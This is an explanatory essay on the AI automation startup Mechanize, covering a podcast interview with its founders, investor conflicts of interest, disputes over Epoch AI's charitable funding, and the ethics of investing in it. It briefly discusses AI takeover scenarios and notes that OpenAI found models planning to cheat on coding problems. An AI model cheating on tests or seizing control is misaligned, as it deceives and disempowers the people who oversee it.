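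Patel argued with Erdil and Besiroglu for much of the three hours. Erdil expected AI that could do every remote job to arrive around 2045, and Patel kept asking why it would take so long when recent progress had been so rapid. On the danger of an AI takeover, Erdil said that the United States could invade Guatemala but doesn't, because it has little to gain. Patel brought up the East India Company, which could have kept trading in India but conquered it instead. Besiroglu thought humans and AIs would negotiate a settlement, since war is wasteful. Patel replied that people might peacefully give up control because they were outmatched, and that this would still be a takeover.

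The discussion of whether Mechanize was a good idea began two hours and twelve minutes in and lasted about seven minutes. Patel asked why the founders wanted to automate labour as fast as possible when many people thought that was dangerous. Erdil said automation would bring enormous wealth and new products. He also said, much as Besiroglu told TechCrunch, that people would have capital to rely on when wages eventually fell. Patel asked why speed mattered so much if it made a good outcome less likely.

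The founders believed a pause in AI development would achieve little because safety research depends on large amounts of computing power. Erdil said that researchers limited to the computing budgets of 2016 would have discovered none of what has since proved useful. Besiroglu estimated that a year's delay would cost perhaps tens of trillions of dollars in consumption.

Erdil then offered a much bigger number, suggesting that each year of delay might mean the deaths of 100 million people alive today, or even 200 million. At the $10 million economists sometimes assign to a life, the lower figure comes to a quadrillion dollars. But only about 60 million people die each year from all causes, so even a technology that ended death altogether could not save 100 million people by arriving a year sooner. Patel didn't challenge the figure. He responded reasonably to Erdil's wider argument by arguing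 that the arrival of powerful AI would be an unusually good moment to influence the distant future.

He also didn't ask who would buy the company's products, how it would make money or why the founders had left Epoch. That may just be because the show is mostly about ideas. Still, his questions did Mechanize little harm, and three hours on the podcast was excellent publicity. The audience included many possible customers and recruits, and Besiroglu was advertising for engineers as part of the launch.

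Patel didn't hide his investment, and anyone who read the notes could take it into account when judging the interview. The disclosure does not show how much he stood to gain or whether the investment influenced his decision to interview the founders that day. He seems to disclose his investments in writing as a usual practice, since he used almost the same words in the notes for an interview with Reiner Pope, the head of the chip startup MatX.

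Some independent writers follow a stricter rule. *Investing and Advising*, from the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, explains that its writer stopped making new investments in 2022 to remain unbiased, and promises to disclose any holding in a company the newsletter mentions. Under a rule like that, Patel could not have both invested in Mechanize and featured it on his show. He doesn't appear to have said publicly why he did both.

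### How critics responded to the interview

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, gave the longest response. He found the interview "highly frustrating at times" and called his review largely a collection of "mini-rants". The rants are about Erdil's and Besiroglu's arguments. He mentions Patel's investment only by quoting the launch announcement, and he does not comment on the backers.

Mowshowitz thought the founders were badly wrong about how soon AI would transform the economy. They had pointed out that AI had so far automated very little of it, which he compared to noting how few Covid cases there were in February 2020, just before they grew exponentially. He also called it "patently absurd" to deny that a shortage of good reasoning holds the economy back. And he doubted that people could live off their capital once wages fell, because he expected them to lose that capital over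 time in a world where AIs held most of the power.

Mowshowitz's judgement of the company depended on how soon superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would arrive. If it was decades away, automating ordinary work would mainly make life better, and speeding it up could make sense. But he believed superintelligence was close, in which case automating work would bring it closer and leave less time to prepare. He still accepted that the founders' decision followed naturally from their own beliefs.

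Mowshowitz's review is fairly favourable to Patel, and he several times sides with him against the guests. The harshest passage is about an exchange in which Patel conceded "some evidence that they're good boys", meaning that current AI models behave well, and Erdil insisted there was more than some. Mowshowitz was appalled, but he directed his anger at the guests for having run what he considered an AI safety organisation with so little understanding. His quotation stops just before Patel's next point, that OpenAI had found models planning to cheat on coding problems.

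At least one listener objected to Patel's investment, or expected others to. In an online recommendation of the podcast, this person praised Patel's interviewing but told readers to ignore the recommendation if they thought Mechanize was harmful and didn't want to support anyone funding it. The idea of boycotting Patel over the investment doesn't seem to have spread.

Mowshowitz's indifference to the backers fits his lack of worry about more money going into AI. He had explained his reasoning to Nathan Labenz in the podcast episode *Is o3 AGI?* about a day after the launch. He used to be wary of any work on AI capabilities because it might speed up the whole field, but he thought that by 2025 the field had so much momentum that a little more investment or revenue hardly mattered.

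This only partly defends Mechanize's funders. Mowshowitz still worried that a startup might solve a problem the labs had been too disorganised to solve, and so help them automate their own research. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in a reply quoted by thezvi that if Mechanize supplied the practical skills that clever models lacked, cleverer models would become more valuable and the labs would have more reason to race for them. On this view, even a small investment could do a lot of harm if it helped supply those skills. But Mechanize had no trouble raising money and would probably have found the same amount elsewhere.

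Mowshowitz, who advised the venture firm Lionheart Ventures, also told Labenz that if the founders had come to him for investment, he would have wanted to hear why their work was good for the world. He would have been sceptical but willing to listen. Labenz was more favourable and hoped Mechanize might draw some of OpenAI's attention away from superintelligence and towards a reliable assistant. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had a similar hope when he welcomed the company as a push towards specialised AI.

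### The complaint about Epoch AI's charitable funding

In the same conversation, Mowshowitz compared the founders to people who quit a world-saving project to open a cupcake shop. He said he likes cupcakes but would be disappointed to lose good people. He also said it would matter whether they were abusing money that nonprofits had given them for a specific purpose, though he raised this as a question, not an accusation.

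Others were less careful in describing Epoch's funding, much of which had come from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving. Ben Landau-Taylor, quoted by thezvi, joked that Open Philanthropy was in effect funding AI startups through safety nonprofits. In a later online discussion, a commenter wrote that the founders had basically taken Open Philanthropy's money to develop a startup idea.

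When another commenter asked for a source, the first withdrew any suggestion that Open Philanthropy had knowingly funded Mechanize, saying this was "not correct", and promised to edit the comment. The first commenter still thought the grants had probably supported early work on the startup through the founders' salaries, but had found no evidence that the founders were building its product while at Epoch. The best evidence offered was an Epoch essay arguing that most of AI's value will come from broad automation. The essay shows that the founders developed the idea behind Mechanize in a job paid for by charity, but that job was to study the economics of automation.

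The grants helped Mechanize indirectly, because its founders left Epoch with expertise and a reputation that charitable money had helped them build. The same is true of anyone who leaves a nonprofit for a company. Whether the donors had a right to feel cheated depends on what Epoch had led them to expect.

Here the evidence is mixed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said Epoch's people had clearly presented themselves as caring about safety. He quoted a statement by Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, from three months before the launch, that AI risks were worth taking seriously. Sevilla did not join Mechanize, so his statement is better evidence about Epoch than about the three founders. He has said he became more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more, and that he tried to be open about the change.

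In February 2023 Epoch was raising money to cover its work until September 2025, so it could still have been spending donations from people worried about AI risk after its leaders had become less worried. After the launch, one commenter asked whether a nonprofit in that position should offer to return what it hasn't spent. The commenter also saw a case against a refund, since the donors had paid for forecasts and data and received them. Epoch's work remained useful to people who disagreed with its director.

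The founders' defenders mostly denied that there was any promise to break. Tao Lin, who had never thought of the three as safety advocates, wrote that they had been "allies in one context, but no longer". Richard Ngo accepted part of this but thought they had gained enough from the AI safety community for his criticism to stand. Austin Chen of Manifund later called the idea of a betrayal "quite fake", arguing that people should be free to start new organisations and that Epoch had kept doing well without the three.

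None of this reflects directly on Patel or Abramovitch, because they invested their own money. Abramovitch may even have kept charitable funds out of the company by steering the founders away from forming a nonprofit, which would have had to seek donations.

### The dispute over Abramovitch's investment

Abramovitch was an unusual backer for Mechanize. According to Manifund, he had given away about $1.5 million, more than 60 per cent of his lifetime earnings, mostly to animal charities. He was an early supporter of the Shrimp Welfare Project, which provides equipment to stun farmed shrimp before slaughter. In 2023 Manifund gave him $100,000 to distribute to AI safety projects. He used it to back several researchers early, including Marius Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland, who were starting the AI safety organisations Apollo Research and Timaeus respectively.

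When Manifund advertised his new animal welfare fund in spring 2026, it described these grants under the heading of his AI safety record, with the Mechanize investment directly after them. A commenter said they wouldn't count the investment in favour of anyone's safety record, because Mechanize wanted to build AI to replace human labour and "actively" denied that misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people didn't intend) was a concern.

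The description of the company was a little too strong, at least judging by the interview with Patel. Erdil said he saw no evidence that AIs would turn against people as they became superintelligent, but he accepted that a takeover was possible and suggested giving today's systems good values. Still, he clearly thought the risk was much smaller than most safety researchers do. The commenter was right that the investment didn't belong in that part of the post.

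Abramovitch largely agreed, and defended himself by pointing to the roughly $450,000 he had given away in five months, partly thanks to Mechanize. If Manifund's $1.5 million includes those gifts, he made nearly a third of his lifetime donations in those five months. The investment had therefore plausibly changed how much he could afford to give, though he also had income from trading.

He may have given a different defence a year earlier. Soon after the launch, a commenter who disclosed an investment in Mechanize, probably Abramovitch, wrote that they were far more concerned about labs trying to build "geniuses in a data center" than about economically useful AI. The commenter added that the founders, especially Barnett, had engaged with arguments about AI risk more than most people. Someone later asked whether the commenter still held this view now that Mechanize was making RL environments,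 which also help labs build the "geniuses". It was a good question, because the original defence depended on the two kinds of AI being developed separately.

Chen defended the investment on broader grounds. Chen assumed by default that most for-profit companies are good for the world, because people only trade when both sides gain and because companies keep just 2.2 per cent of the value they create. Chen also liked seeing people with similar values get rich, since they often spend the money well. Besiroglu had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate at least a tenth of one's income. Chen thought Mechanize was not very different from Asana, the office software company whose co-founder Dustin Moskovitz became Open Philanthropy's main donor.

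### Can donating the profits make up for the harm?

Chen's general case for companies doesn't address the commenter's objection. When a lab buys an RL environment, the lab and Mechanize both expect to gain, but the commenter was worried about everyone else. Such effects on outsiders, which economists call externalities, are the standard exception to the argument from trade. Nobody claims that Asana's software might contribute to a catastrophe, so the comparison works only if one already assumes that Mechanize is harmless.

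The 2.2 per cent figure weakens the argument from donations. If owners keep only that share of the value their company creates, its effect on everyone else is about 44 times as large as the profit. If that effect were harmful, donating all the profit would offset only a small part of the harm, unless each donated dollar did about 44 times as much good as a dollar of ordinary spending. Many effective altruists believe the best charities achieve something like that, so the donations could still outweigh the harm, depending on its size.

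The possible harm from AI is so large that a very small increase in risk could outweigh the gifts. Suppose, for illustration, that a good charity can save a life for $5,000. Abramovitch's $450,000 would then save 90 lives. His investment would cancel out that benefit if it raised the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by one in 90 million. If he would have given half the money anyway, only 45 of those lives count, and the threshold falls to about one in 180 million. Nobody can measure one investor's effect on the risk that precisely. Someone who thinks Mechanize makes the world safer or makes no difference will see the donations as pure gain, while someone who thinks it is dangerous has no reason to be reassured by them.

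Abramovitch's better defence is that his money replaced part of another investor's. If Mechanize would have raised the same amount without him, his investment did little to speed up AI, and it moved some of the profits to someone who gives away most of his income. This could justify investing even in a company that does harm. The defence is weaker if his early offer or his advice about the company's structure helped the founders get started, and the investor he displaced may have put the money into another AI startup instead.

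The arithmetic also leaves out a moral objection. His donations help shrimp and chickens, while an AI catastrophe would harm people who never agreed to the exchange. Someone who judges actions only by their total results can weigh the benefit against the harm, but many others would say that helping one group doesn't give anyone permission to endanger another.

Other donors have faced the same choice. An early investor in Anthropic has said his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, so the money at least goes toward the problem his investment might worsen. A critic replied that investing in an AI company can look like endorsing it and can make it socially harder to speak out against it later. That difficulty would also apply to Abramovitch, since his new fund planned to press AI labs to take animals into account and to support watchdogs on the use of AI in farming.
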